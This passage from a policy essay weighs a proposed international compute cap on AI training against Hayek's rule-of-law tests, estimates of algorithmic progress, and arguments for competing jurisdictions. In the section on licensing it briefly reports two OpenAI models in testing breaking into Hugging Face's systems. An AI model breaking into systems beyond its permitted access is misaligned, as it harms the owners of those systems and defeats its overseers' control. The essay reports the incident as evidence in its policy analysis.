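This middle band runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues describe models at the bottom of it as innocuous so far. Any developer who wanted a better new general-purpose model would have to train it within the band. In practice, the draft is therefore a licensing scheme with a cap at 10^24 FLOP.

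A treaty could impose the same cap with less discretion. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same limits on training as MIRI's draft. But its training article has no list of approved methods, and a developer may go ahead if the agency does not reply within 30 days. The agency can extend that period any number of times, though governments can appeal against excessive delay. Exemptions need a two-thirds vote of a fifteen-member council, whereas in MIRI's draft the Director-General decides which activities are safe enough to exempt, unless one of the two governments objects.

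Exemptions are awkward for defenders of a cap. Scher and colleagues mention self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and exempting those would make the cap less burdensome. But the Director-General would then have to judge which uses of AI deserve more compute, a small version of the planner's task. Hayek thought equal treatment without exceptions was the main protection against oppressive rules, because people who must obey a rule themselves are less likely to make it too strict.

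### Equal for whom?

By that reasoning, the draft has one strength. The two governments that would control the limits would have reason not to make them stricter than they thought necessary, because most of the companies the limits would hurt are based in their countries and the cap would also bind their own armies and laboratories. Miotti's 2023 treaty is weaker on this point because its agency could do AI research that everyone else would have to give up.

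The cap would treat companies less equally. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Their owners could keep running them, but a newcomer could not train a rival with as much compute. The rule names no firms, but its drafters could easily list the ones it protects. Existing models are exempt partly because many are already public, so nobody could stop people from using them. A ban could be enforced on models that companies keep on their own computers, but it would take away services that many people rely on.

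### Licensing each model

Hayek thought a government could reasonably require a license to sell poisons or firearms, provided that anyone who met published conditions had a right to one and could enforce that right in an independent court. An official could not refuse a license on the ground that the area did not need another shop.

Amodei's proposal for outside tests before release could meet this standard in part. If the law required that a model not give working instructions for a nerve agent in a specified series of tests, a judge could check the result. If it required only that the risks be acceptable, the developer would depend on what officials considered acceptable at the time.

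Licensing has the advantage of using knowledge about the particular model. A cap treats two models alike if they took the same compute to train, even if one can only translate and the other can break into computer networks. Scher and colleagues concede this and would prefer to limit what a system can do, but they say nobody can reliably predict its abilities before training it. They also want to stop developers before a dangerous system exists, whereas Amodei's tests would come after training. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were still in testing, which suggests that a license for release can come too late.

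The best argument for calling a fixed compute cap the least discretionary instrument available is that officials can measure compute even when they cannot judge a system in advance, and they have no reason to favor one applicant over another. Scher and colleagues add that numerical limits prevent disputes over the meaning of words, citing the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. These arguments support only the cap, however, and do not justify the inspectors' unexplained veto over smaller runs.

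### The research bans

Article VIII restricts research because developers could otherwise get around the cap by finding methods that need less compute. It covers better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training outside monitored sites or evading the thresholds, better manufacturing of AI chips, and the design of faster or more efficient chips. A division of the technical body sorts work in these fields into "controlled" research, which it monitors, and "banned" research, which nobody may carry out, fund, teach or publish. It may also change the boundaries. Research on applications such as medical diagnosis stays legal if it does not advance general abilities.

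Hayek held that a law should make people's freedom depend only on facts they know or can find out. The ban on designing more efficient AI chips meets this condition, since engineers know when they are designing one. But the clause on training methods covers improvements that would "significantly increase" abilities or "dramatically reduce" the compute required. Researchers usually can't tell whether a method does either until they try it.

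The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, shows how hard it is to classify research in advance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about seven. Its inventors at Google presented it in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages, so an official classifying the project beforehand might well have approved it as research on an application. To prevent such surprises, officials would have to stop a great deal of harmless work.

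Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is necessary here because otherwise a compute cap would stop fewer dangerous systems each year. They also expect the restrictions to burden few people, since only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute. If the danger is as great as they believe, their argument is a good reason to accept discretion. But the critics are right that the ban is not a general rule.

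### Changing the number

Critics also object that officials could change the cap. Under Article III, the Director-General may immediately change the training limits, the size at which owners must declare a cluster, and the boundaries of banned research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China accept it.

The power to revise a rule does not in itself turn the rule into a command. Hayek did not object to unelected bodies making rules, as long as they announced the rules before applying them. If the technical body announced in January that the cap would fall to 5 × 10^23 FLOP for everyone the following January, the new cap would still be a general rule, as a lower speed limit is. Because either government can veto a lasting change, the cap might well change too rarely.

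The emergency power is different because it can take effect without notice. A new limit could make the start-up's run illegal halfway through, even though both inspectors had approved it. Article III does not protect training that has already begun.

Defenders of a cap could answer with Hayek's own examples. He accepted that officials may kill a farmer's cattle to stop an epidemic or tear down houses to stop a fire, and halting a dangerous training run looks similar. But he wanted an independent court to be able to check whether the measure was necessary. Under MIRI's draft, only governments can bring a complaint, and the Executive Council decides it. Since the Council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

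The technical body would also both propose the rules and give orders about individual training runs. Hayek argued in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* that bodies with the power to give specific orders are unsuited to making law. Hamowy, in *Law and the Liberal Society*, described governments as moving from general rules to ad hoc administrative commands. The draft gives the technical body both kinds of power from the start, so no such shift would be needed. A separate court and a minimum notice period would remove much of this objection without changing the cap.

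### What generality leaves open

Hayek's tests, that a law be general, known in advance and equal for all, cannot be used to decide how high to set a compute cap. A treaty banning all training above 10^15 FLOP, which one H100 reaches in about a second, would pass these tests and end nearly all work on AI. A cap of 10^30 FLOP would also pass, and it would not have stopped any training run carried out so far.

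Hayek admitted that general rules can restrict liberty severely, though he thought this unlikely outside religion, and gave the Scottish Sabbath as a fairly harmless example. He considered conformity with the rule of law necessary but not sufficient for a free economy to work. A ban on phosphorus matches, for instance, passed his tests for law, but a government still had to compare its benefits with its costs, which he thought people nearly always underestimate.

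Making the cap a general rule therefore addresses the fear of arbitrary power much better than it addresses the knowledge problem, because the authority still has to weigh the danger of training at a given amount of compute against the benefits the ban would prevent.

General rules can work despite some ignorance because they leave people free to look for substitutes, as the users of tin did. A compute cap would likewise lead developers to look for ways to get more ability from each operation. With most rules that search is welcome, because it makes the rule easier to obey. Under a compute cap, a successful search could produce the very systems the cap is meant to prevent, so Scher and colleagues want to restrict the search as well.

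## What must an authority know to set a compute cap and keep it current?

Officials who set a compute cap need at least five estimates:

- how capability, and with it danger, depends on training compute
- how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability
- how far compute spent running a model can replace compute spent training it
- how much training developers could spread over sites too small to register
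- what benefits the banned models would have brought.

A compute cap that is too low stops useful work, and one that is too high lets dangerous work go ahead. A reporting threshold that is too low only adds paperwork. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) see thin evidence as a reason to adopt reporting duties, because these produce more evidence. They accept that it can be a legitimate reason to postpone limits on what developers may do, and they say such limits need careful cost-benefit analysis and regular revision.

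### Compute as a stand-in for danger

The main debate about compute thresholds took place in 2024 and concerned reporting and testing, not bans. An American executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU had just adopted a threshold of 10^25. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, called both thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. She pointed out that small models were overtaking much larger ones. Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon, with 180 billion. Neither government had explained why it chose its number, and she doubted that anyone could choose well, because researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

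In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) replied that a threshold only has to work as a first filter. It selects models for closer review, which then determines what the developer must do. Compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training and an outsider, such as the company renting out the chips, can check it. Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold spares small firms.

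Later evidence supports each side on a different point. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. On average, ten times as much compute raised a score of 50% on a broad exam to about 69%. Compute accounted for 80–90% of performance among the best models, which favors Heim and Koessler, but it explained only 32% of the differences across all 809. Even after allowing for developer and release date, some models used compute 41 times as efficiently as others, a bigger gap than the one between the European and American thresholds.

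The link has probably weakened at the top as well. According to *AI software progress*, a collection of findings by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. It had shifted its effort from pre-training, the long first run on text, to the training that follows. Heim and Koessler's advice that regulators count only pre-training compute is therefore out of date. They gave it because later stages usually added only about 1% more compute.

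Exam scores also measure ability, which is only an indirect measure of danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, and notes that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one field while doing badly on general tests.

The 2024 defense of thresholds does not extend to a cap, which uses compute to determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler wrote that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues more bluntly that compute is too imperfect a proxy to determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

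*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that the limit should be set in compute because tests of dangerous abilities can only find dangers that the testers thought of. Officials should then use the tests to recalibrate the limit. This is reasonable if unknown dangers are the main worry, but somebody still has to choose the initial limit. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. They chose a low cap because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

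### Thresholds in law

The thresholds now in force all work as filters. In the EU, a model that passes 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the legal test is whether a model has these capabilities, and that compute is one criterion among several. A company can argue that its model lacks them, and the European Commission can designate a model that used less compute. The Commission can also change the threshold.

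President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, but its 10^26 figure remains in state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to developers of models above that level and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2027, a state agency must recommend updates to these definitions every year. New York's law also uses 10^26. These laws only partly follow the expert advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report warns against using training compute alone, partly because compute doesn't reflect how widely people use a model, but it also describes generic thresholds based on the developer, such as revenue tests, as generally undesirable.

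A fixed reporting threshold catches more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. Regulators short of staff may therefore want to raise the threshold. Hooker proposed automatically resetting it to a percentile of the models released each year, so that it always catches the leaders. That would work for reporting but would defeat the purpose of a cap, which has to hold the leaders back and come down as methods improve.

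### How fast a cap goes out of date

Suppose better methods cut the training compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would then take a twenty-seventh of that, or about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, in three years. An authority that had set its cap at 10^24 FLOP would have to lower it to that level to hold capability constant.

A common estimate of algorithmic progress is a factor of three a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly three or four, one of them a guess by Amodei, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six. The newest estimate, from October 2026, is slightly lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates and got a factor of about 2.5 a year, which would put the cap at 6.3 × 10^22 after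 three years. But the pool gives most weight to a measure of the compute needed to run models, while a training cap depends on the compute needed to train them.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of ten times a year for algorithmic progress in training, but other estimates vary widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found 1.6 times a year in a public contest to train small models quickly on fixed data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of six times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest estimate, although the median in the same analysis is 16.

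| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap after three years, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times (range 1.5 to 7.5) | 6.3 × 10^22 |
| The example above | 3 times | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| Epoch AI | 10 times (80% range 2 to 50) | 1 × 10^21 |
| MIRI | 60 times | 4.6 × 10^18 |

The highest and lowest caps differ by a factor of about 50,000. One H100 chip at full speed would take twelve days to reach 10^21 FLOP and a little over an hour to reach 4.6 × 10^18. Inspectors who track clusters of chips would be very unlikely to find either run. If the high estimates are right, lowering the cap cannot hold capability constant for long, and a treaty has to slow the improvement itself, as MIRI's draft tries to do by restricting research.

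The sources disagree partly because they measure different things. Gundlach keeps the training data the same, whereas Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the overall gain. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one, which is called distillation. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, the small model kept 97% of the large one's abilities using about 3% of the compute. Developers could still use distillation under a cap that left existing large models in use.

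The table may exaggerate how far a cap must fall, because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains it measured, at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from an older design to the transformer. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over a decade might be only twentyfold. A falling cap would push developers towards scales where improvements have helped less. It might also slow new improvements, since Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. But Mertens and colleagues found that, in about two years, the compute needed to reach one low exam score fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller ones were included.

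If an authority misjudges how fast efficiency improves, its cap will be well off target within a few years. If it lowers the cap threefold each year while efficiency improves tenfold, then after three years developers can legally train what would take 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP today, which is more than GPT-4 took. If efficiency improves only 1.6-fold a year, the same schedule makes the cap more than six times stricter than its drafters intended after three years. Annual tests of what developers can achieve just under the cap would reveal either mistake, but only after the models exist.

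### Running models and spreading the work

Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, also takes compute, and a model often does better when it uses more compute on a problem. Reasoning models do this by working through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that on some science and mathematics tests, the early ones gained as much as they would have from about ten times the training compute. On such tests, a reasoning model at a cap of 10^24 would match an older kind at 10^25. Part of the gain comes from extra training, and the gain may be smaller for work without clear right answers. But the general effect seems large. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the best models have advanced by 14 points a year on its capability index since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

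The amount of inference available is growing too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that training thresholds remain a useful first screen but do not govern what happens to a model after training. To cover inference, an authority would have to limit how people use models that are already legal, so it would need to know much more about particular uses.

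Developers might also avoid a cap by dividing a training run among clusters too small to require registration. Hyperdimensional's essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* identified this as a problem for thresholds. By MIRI's figures, a cluster of sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Eight such clusters could do it in three months if splitting the work caused no delay. In practice, exchanging updates over the internet slows them down, and the authority has to know by how much. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect released a model with 10 billion parameters that it had trained on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, that took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a seventeenth of MIRI's cap. Officials could lower the size at which owners must register a cluster, but they would then have to inspect many more universities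 and small firms.

An authority would also have to verify companies' compute totals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that existing rules rely on the companies' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

A growing number of chips can make cheating faster even if the cap and the methods stay the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the halted leader. After two years of growth in compute, it would need less than 6, so the leader would have less time to discover the cheating and respond. In this example, the pause remains worthwhile for both countries for about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These figures depend on assumed values, including compute that doubles every six months.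 Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, which suggests that these changes would happen more slowly.

### The benefits of the banned models

Estimates of forgone benefits are the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues list "beneficial AI capabilities" among the things lost under their agreement but don't quantify them. Since people could keep using existing models, the loss would be the difference between what those models can do and what later ones would have done. Estimating that difference largely requires the kind of knowledge that Hayek thought people acquire only by trying things out.

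Any estimate would also soon be out of date. Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. An official who had estimated the value of AI to mathematicians in the spring would have had to redo the estimate by the autumn.

### A cap or a tax?

An authority that does not know what a limit will cost could tax compute and let developers decide how much to use. Developers would pay the tax for training runs they know are valuable and drop marginal ones, so officials would not need to know the value of each run.

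Martin Weitzman, an American economist, worked out when this is better than a fixed limit in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). To apply his model, let the quantity be the amount of compute that developers give up. The benefit of giving up one more unit is added safety, which shrinks as they give up more. The cost is the value of the lost work, which grows. Officials aim for the amount at which they expect the two to be equal. Developers then learn the true cost, which is higher or lower than expected by a random shock. Under a cap they give up the planned amount whatever the shock. Under a tax they give up compute until the cost of one more unit equals the tax, so they give up less when costs turn out high and more when costs turn out low. The expected advantage of the tax over the cap is

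(s² / 2C''²) × (B'' + C'')

Here s² is the variance of the shock, C'' is the slope of marginal cost, and B'' is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative. The tax is better if marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and the cap is better if marginal benefit is steeper.

Suppose officials expect marginal benefit and marginal cost to be equal at 10, so they set a tax of 10. A shock then raises or lowers marginal cost by 2 with equal odds, so its variance s² is 4. Marginal cost rises by 1 with each unit given up (C'' = 1). If costs turn out 2 higher, developers under the tax give up two fewer units than planned. Marginal cost over those two units falls from 12 to 10, an average of 11, so they save 22.

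- With B'' = −3, the marginal benefit of those units runs from 10 up to 16, and the public loses 26 in safety. The tax does worse than the cap by 4.
- With B'' = −0.5, it runs from 10 to 11, and the public loses 21. The tax does better by 1.

A shock of −2 leads to the same two results, so these are also the averages that the formula gives.

Weitzman's result assumes that marginal cost and benefit are close to straight lines near the planned amount, and that the shock moves marginal cost up or down without changing its slope. It also assumes that officials set the tax or cap once, before they know the size of the shock, and that developers obey it. Officials are assumed to care about the average result and give no extra weight to the worst case. Uncertainty about benefits does not affect the choice between a tax and a cap, provided it is unrelated to uncertainty about costs.

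If the shocks to marginal cost and marginal benefit are correlated, the tax's advantage changes by −cov/C'', where cov is their covariance. Robert Stavins, an environmental economist, showed in 1996 that this term can change which policy is better. In the second case above, a covariance of 1.5 turns the tax's advantage of 1 into a disadvantage of 0.5. A positive covariance is plausible for AI. If a new method makes each operation more powerful, giving up compute costs developers more and also prevents more danger. Under a tax, developers would then use more compute when it had become more dangerous.

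A cap also looks better if danger rises sharply beyond some scale, because the marginal benefit curve is then steep. But officials do not know where that point is, and averaging over its possible locations makes the curve flatter. The curve could still be steep if the possible loss is large enough, so the choice depends on disputed estimates of danger.

Weitzman's model fits AI badly in two ways. It limits a total quantity, whereas the danger from AI probably depends more on the largest single training runs. A flat tax per FLOP might discourage hundreds of small projects while the richest company paid the tax and trained the largest model. A tax that rose steeply with the size of the run would avoid this, but it would work much like a cap. The model also assumes that a limit fixes the quantity that matters, but a compute cap fixes an input. The capability developers can get from a given amount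 of compute grows every year at a rate nobody knows well, so the cap provides less of the certainty that is its main advantage over a tax.

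## What do competing jurisdictions provide that a single regulator cannot?

Suppose a world regulator had excellent staff and a rule that met all of Hayek's tests. Defenders of jurisdictional competition would still expect the world to lose three things by relying on it:

- Sorting: people can choose among different rules and live under the ones they like.
- Discipline: a government that abuses its power loses people and capital to its rivals.
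- Discovery: different rules produce results that everyone can compare.

Sorting and discipline work only if people or firms can move between jurisdictions, but discovery could work even with closed borders, as long as governments watched one another and copied what succeeded.

### Choosing a town

Economists in the 1950s doubted that any market could show how much people want of a public good, such as policing, because each person has a reason to understate his wishes and let others pay. Charles Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, accepted this for national governments but not for local ones. A family leaving the city can compare the schools, parks and taxes of many suburbs, and by choosing one it reveals what it wants, much as a shopper does. His model has seven assumptions:

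1. People can move freely, and they go to the community that best fits their fixed preferences.
2. They know how communities differ in taxes and spending.
3. They have many communities to choose from.
4. Jobs do not tie them down. Tiebout imagined that everyone lived on dividends.
5. No community's services help or harm another community.
6. Each community has an ideal size, at which its services cost least per resident, because something such as land is in fixed supply.
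7. Communities below their ideal size try to attract residents, and those above it try to lose some.

Tiebout illustrated a community's ideal size with a town of 13,000 people who want 500 yards of beach. If the town has 600 yards, it cannot take in another 13,000 people who want the same, because it would be 400 yards short. The people it turns away must find a similar town or settle for something worse. Everyone gets closer to what they want when there are more towns and the towns differ more.

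Tiebout knew these assumptions were extreme. He noted that moving is expensive, and that the more it costs, the worse the match between people and services. He thought his argument applied "with less force" even to American states, and it must apply with much less force to countries. In 2024 the United Nations counted 304 million people living outside their country of birth or citizenship, under 4% of the world's population. Tiebout also thought communities might need to integrate some services where spillovers were large enough, and he gave the FBI as an example.

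The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, complains that his paper, which dealt with local services such as beaches and schools, has become the main intellectual foundation for tax competition between countries. Companies move more easily than families, and Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* predicts that AI will make them even more mobile, because AI workers can move between data centers. But a company's choice of a country for its lax safety rules shows what the company wants, which may differ from what residents want.

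### The threat of leaving

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gave economists their usual terms for this. People who dislike how an organization treats them can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Hirschman wanted to explain why the Nigerian railways served their customers badly even though trucks competed with them. The customers most likely to complain had switched to trucks, and the railways could survive losing them because the government covered their losses. Exit disciplines an organization only if the loss hurts it, and it can also remove the people who would have demanded reform. Hirschman later found that exit and voice had helped each other in East Germany in 1989, when some people fled through Hungary while others marched in Leipzig, and the government fell.

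Developers could not escape a worldwide rule by moving their training runs abroad, so they could only try to change it. This might lead them to lobby the regulator harder, but whether that would improve the rule depends on who can afford to lobby.

James Buchanan, a founder of public choice, made the ability to leave a jurisdiction part of a theory of constitutions. *The Power to Tax* (1980), which he wrote with Geoffrey Brennan, treats government as a "Leviathan" that takes as much revenue as it can. Suppose moving abroad would cost a factory owner the equivalent of $2 million a year. A government of this kind can charge him up to $2 million a year more than its best rival would for the same services before he leaves. If there is no rival, this limit disappears.

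The evidence for this effect on taxes is mixed. In 1985 Wallace Oates compared American states, and then 43 countries, and found no clear tendency for decentralized governments to be smaller. Some later research on American counties did find that tendency. Governments may also be less greedy than Brennan and Buchanan assumed, in which case the threat of exit could stop them from raising money for things their citizens want.

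In 1995, the Stanford political scientist Barry Weingast set out what a federation needs for competition to restrain its governments. Local governments must have the main responsibility for the economy and bear the cost of their own overspending. A central government must keep the market open, so that no member can shut out another's goods, and the division of powers must be hard for the center to change. One of his examples was 18th-century England, where new industries grew up outside the old towns, beyond the reach of restrictive local rules. In his account, competition depends on a center that keeps borders open, but the world has no central authority nearly as strong, so a country can refuse to admit people who want to leave another.

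Many people are too poor to move. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* used a survey of over 500 households to argue that this matters less than it seems. Most shoppers don't compare prices, but stores compete for the few who do, which lowers prices for everyone. In the same way, a minority of well-informed movers can keep local governments efficient for all. This works where movers and stayers want the same things, such as honest police and clean streets. If the movers are rich and want low taxes while the stayers need public clinics, a government that competes for movers may close the clinics.

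### The best of ten

Competing jurisdictions let people discover which rules work better, and this is the part of the argument closest to the knowledge problem. Hayek observed in *The Constitution of Liberty* that a legislature can change a law "only discontinuously and for all at the same time", whereas people can compare rules when groups live by partly different ones. For this reason, he wanted local authorities to compete within an area where people could move freely. He also thought that until individual freedom was much safer, a world state would probably endanger civilization more than war did.

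Americans usually take the idea from Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman 2007) reports that Supreme Court opinions have since used his remark to defend state powers over matters from medical marijuana to jury trials. His condition that the rest of the country face no risk is premise J4 of the competition objection.

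A simple calculation shows how much discovery can be worth. Suppose that nobody can tell good policies from bad ones in advance, and that their results follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. A world with a single policy gets an average result. If ten countries choose independently, the best of the ten will on average lie 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. For n policies the figure is

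∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where φ is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ is the share of policies that do worse than x.

| Independent policies | Average lead of the best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

In an invented example, ten countries each write a rule for AI tools that read medical scans. The average rule saves 100 lives per million scans, with a standard deviation of 20, so the best of the ten will save about 131 and the worst about 69. Until countries start copying the best rule, the ten together average 100, the same as a single regulator would.

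Several things shrink the gain:

- Governments imitate each other from the start. If the correlation between their results is ρ, the lead falls to 1.54 × √(1−ρ). At a correlation of 0.75 it is 0.77, and the best rule saves 115 lives.
- Results are hard to read. If luck and differences between countries account for half of the variation in the observed results, the apparent winner is really only 1.09 standard deviations above the mean.
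- The best policy for a rich country with many radiologists may not suit a poor country with few.

The table also shows that the first few competing jurisdictions add the most. Five independent blocs would provide three-quarters of the gain from ten, so regional agreements would reduce variety much less than a worldwide one.

A single authority could also test different rules in different places. China's government tried market reforms in special zones such as Shenzhen from 1980 before extending them. But the authority chooses which rules to test, and it may be reluctant to publish evidence that the one it preferred did worst. China's leaders could also see how Hong Kong and Taiwan were doing, but a world regulator would have no outside jurisdictions to learn from.

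### Waiting for somebody else to try

Rival governments may experiment too little because each can wait for the others, an objection Susan Rose-Ackerman made in 1980. A politician who tries something new bears the blame if it fails, but if it works, politicians elsewhere can copy it without taking that risk. Wiseman and Owen's *Federal Laboratories of Democracy* calls the idea of states as laboratories a mythology that survives despite growing recognition of these incentives.

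Callander and Harstad (2015), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, modeled policy experimentation with two districts. An experiment costs k and succeeds with probability p, and a success is worth 1 to each district that adopts it. If k is 0.3 and p is 0.5, a district on its own experiments because its expected gain of 0.5 exceeds the cost. If an identical neighbor is already experimenting, the district's own experiment matters only when it succeeds and the neighbor's fails. The chance of that is 0.25, so the district's expected gain is only 0.25 and it waits. Yet the second experiment is worth making, because both districts would use a success and their combined expected gain of 0.5 exceeds the cost.

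Districts that differ have less reason to wait for each other to experiment, since a neighbor's success is less useful to them. But Callander and Harstad found that each district then exploits this by choosing a policy its neighbor will find less attractive, even when that policy is somewhat worse for itself, to force the neighbor to do its own experimenting. Some of the policy variety that defenders of competition admire can therefore be wasteful.

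Their remedy is for both districts to know in advance that a central government will later impose one district's policy on both. Each district then wants its own policy to win, so it may experiment more and choose a policy that suits its neighbor better, as in a tournament. Harmonization is harmful when it comes, because the loser must accept a policy it likes less, but the prospect of it can improve the earlier experiments. On this view, a global rule might do good if countries first competed to have their own policy adopted as the rule. A compute cap that starts before countries have tried different limits would skip that competition.

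Governments copy each other's policies, so some still experiment rather than wait for others to. Callander and Harstad cite research that attributes most of the late-20th-century move toward market policies to learning from similar countries. They also cite a computer simulation in which many separate searchers outperformed a central one on moderately complex problems.

### Europe's many states

The broadest evidence for competition is that modern economic growth began in Europe, a politically divided continent. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), the economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that Europe combined many rulers with a single community of scholars who wrote to each other across borders. A thinker in trouble at home could move abroad or send his manuscript there. After the Inquisition banned Galileo from publishing, a Dutch printer in Leiden published his *Two New Sciences* in 1638.

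Stanford historian Walter Scheidel asks in *Escape from Rome* (2019) why nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire, which had ruled roughly four-fifths of Europe's people. He examines the moments when a conqueror might have managed it and finds that success would nearly always have required large changes to history. He considers Europe's lasting division essential to its later growth.

Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Mark Koyama and two co-authors tested possible causes of Europe's political division in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023). They divided the map into small cells, each starting as its own state, and simulated neighboring states fighting for territory. Good farmland made a state stronger, while mountains and harsh climates made conquest harder. In their simulations, China usually unified and Europe stayed divided. Either the mountains and coastlines or the location of fertile land was enough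 to produce this pattern. The model explains why Europe had many states, but it does not test whether having many states made Europe rich.

That last step rests on few cases. India spent long periods divided among rival states without starting an industrial revolution. Mokyr's combination of many rulers and shared ideas may explain why Europe differed, though it is hard to be sure from a single case. Rivalry among European states also led to centuries of war.

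Columbus is a favorite example of the benefits of having many royal courts, because he found a sponsor in Spain after Portugal turned him down. The Portuguese experts were right that he had badly underestimated the distance to Asia, so the case fits Hayek's view that trying things reveals what no expert knows. It also shows that the harm from a discovery may fall mostly on people who had no say in the decision, as it did on the people of the Americas.

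### Company charters and ships' flags

An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever it operates, and that state's law governs disputes between its managers and shareholders. Delaware has long attracted more large companies than any other state. In 1974 William Cary, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, called this a "race for the bottom", arguing that managers choose the state and Delaware pleased them at the shareholders' expense. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a badly governed company, so states had to please investors too.

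Robert Daines tested this in 2001. He compared American public companies from 1981 to 1996 and found that investors valued those incorporated in Delaware more highly, relative to their assets, than similar companies elsewhere, which supports Winter. But Guhan Subramanian found in 2004 that the advantage was confined to smaller companies and disappeared after 1996. Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found in 2003 that states with laws protecting managers from takeovers were better at keeping local companies, which supports Cary. Competition for charters doesn't seem to have helped or harmed shareholders much.

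Inference Magazine reports that Tesla and SpaceX recently moved their incorporation from Delaware to Texas and that Dropbox is moving to Nevada. Delaware gets about a third of its revenue from the taxes companies pay to incorporate there, so it had a lot to lose from companies leaving. In 2025 its legislature gave controlling shareholders more protection against lawsuits. The threat of exit clearly influenced the state, but the change may have left small shareholders worse off.

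Shipping is a worse precedent, because a ship can do its damage far from the country where it is registered. Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI* recommends that countries compete for AI companies as they do for ships, whose owners may register them almost anywhere. Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Hong Kong now register over half of the world's freight capacity, while the American share has fallen from 50% in the 1950s to 0.57%. In 1978 the Liberian-registered tanker *Amoco Cadiz* spilled its oil on the coast of Brittany. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports to common standards, so shipowners could still choose where to register but could no longer escape every inspection by doing so.

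### Drugs on two sides of the Atlantic

Medicines provide better evidence, because agencies judge the same products at different times. In 1962, after thalidomide, the United States passed a law requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the new drugs that reached Britain and America over the next decade. Nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as were available only in the United States.

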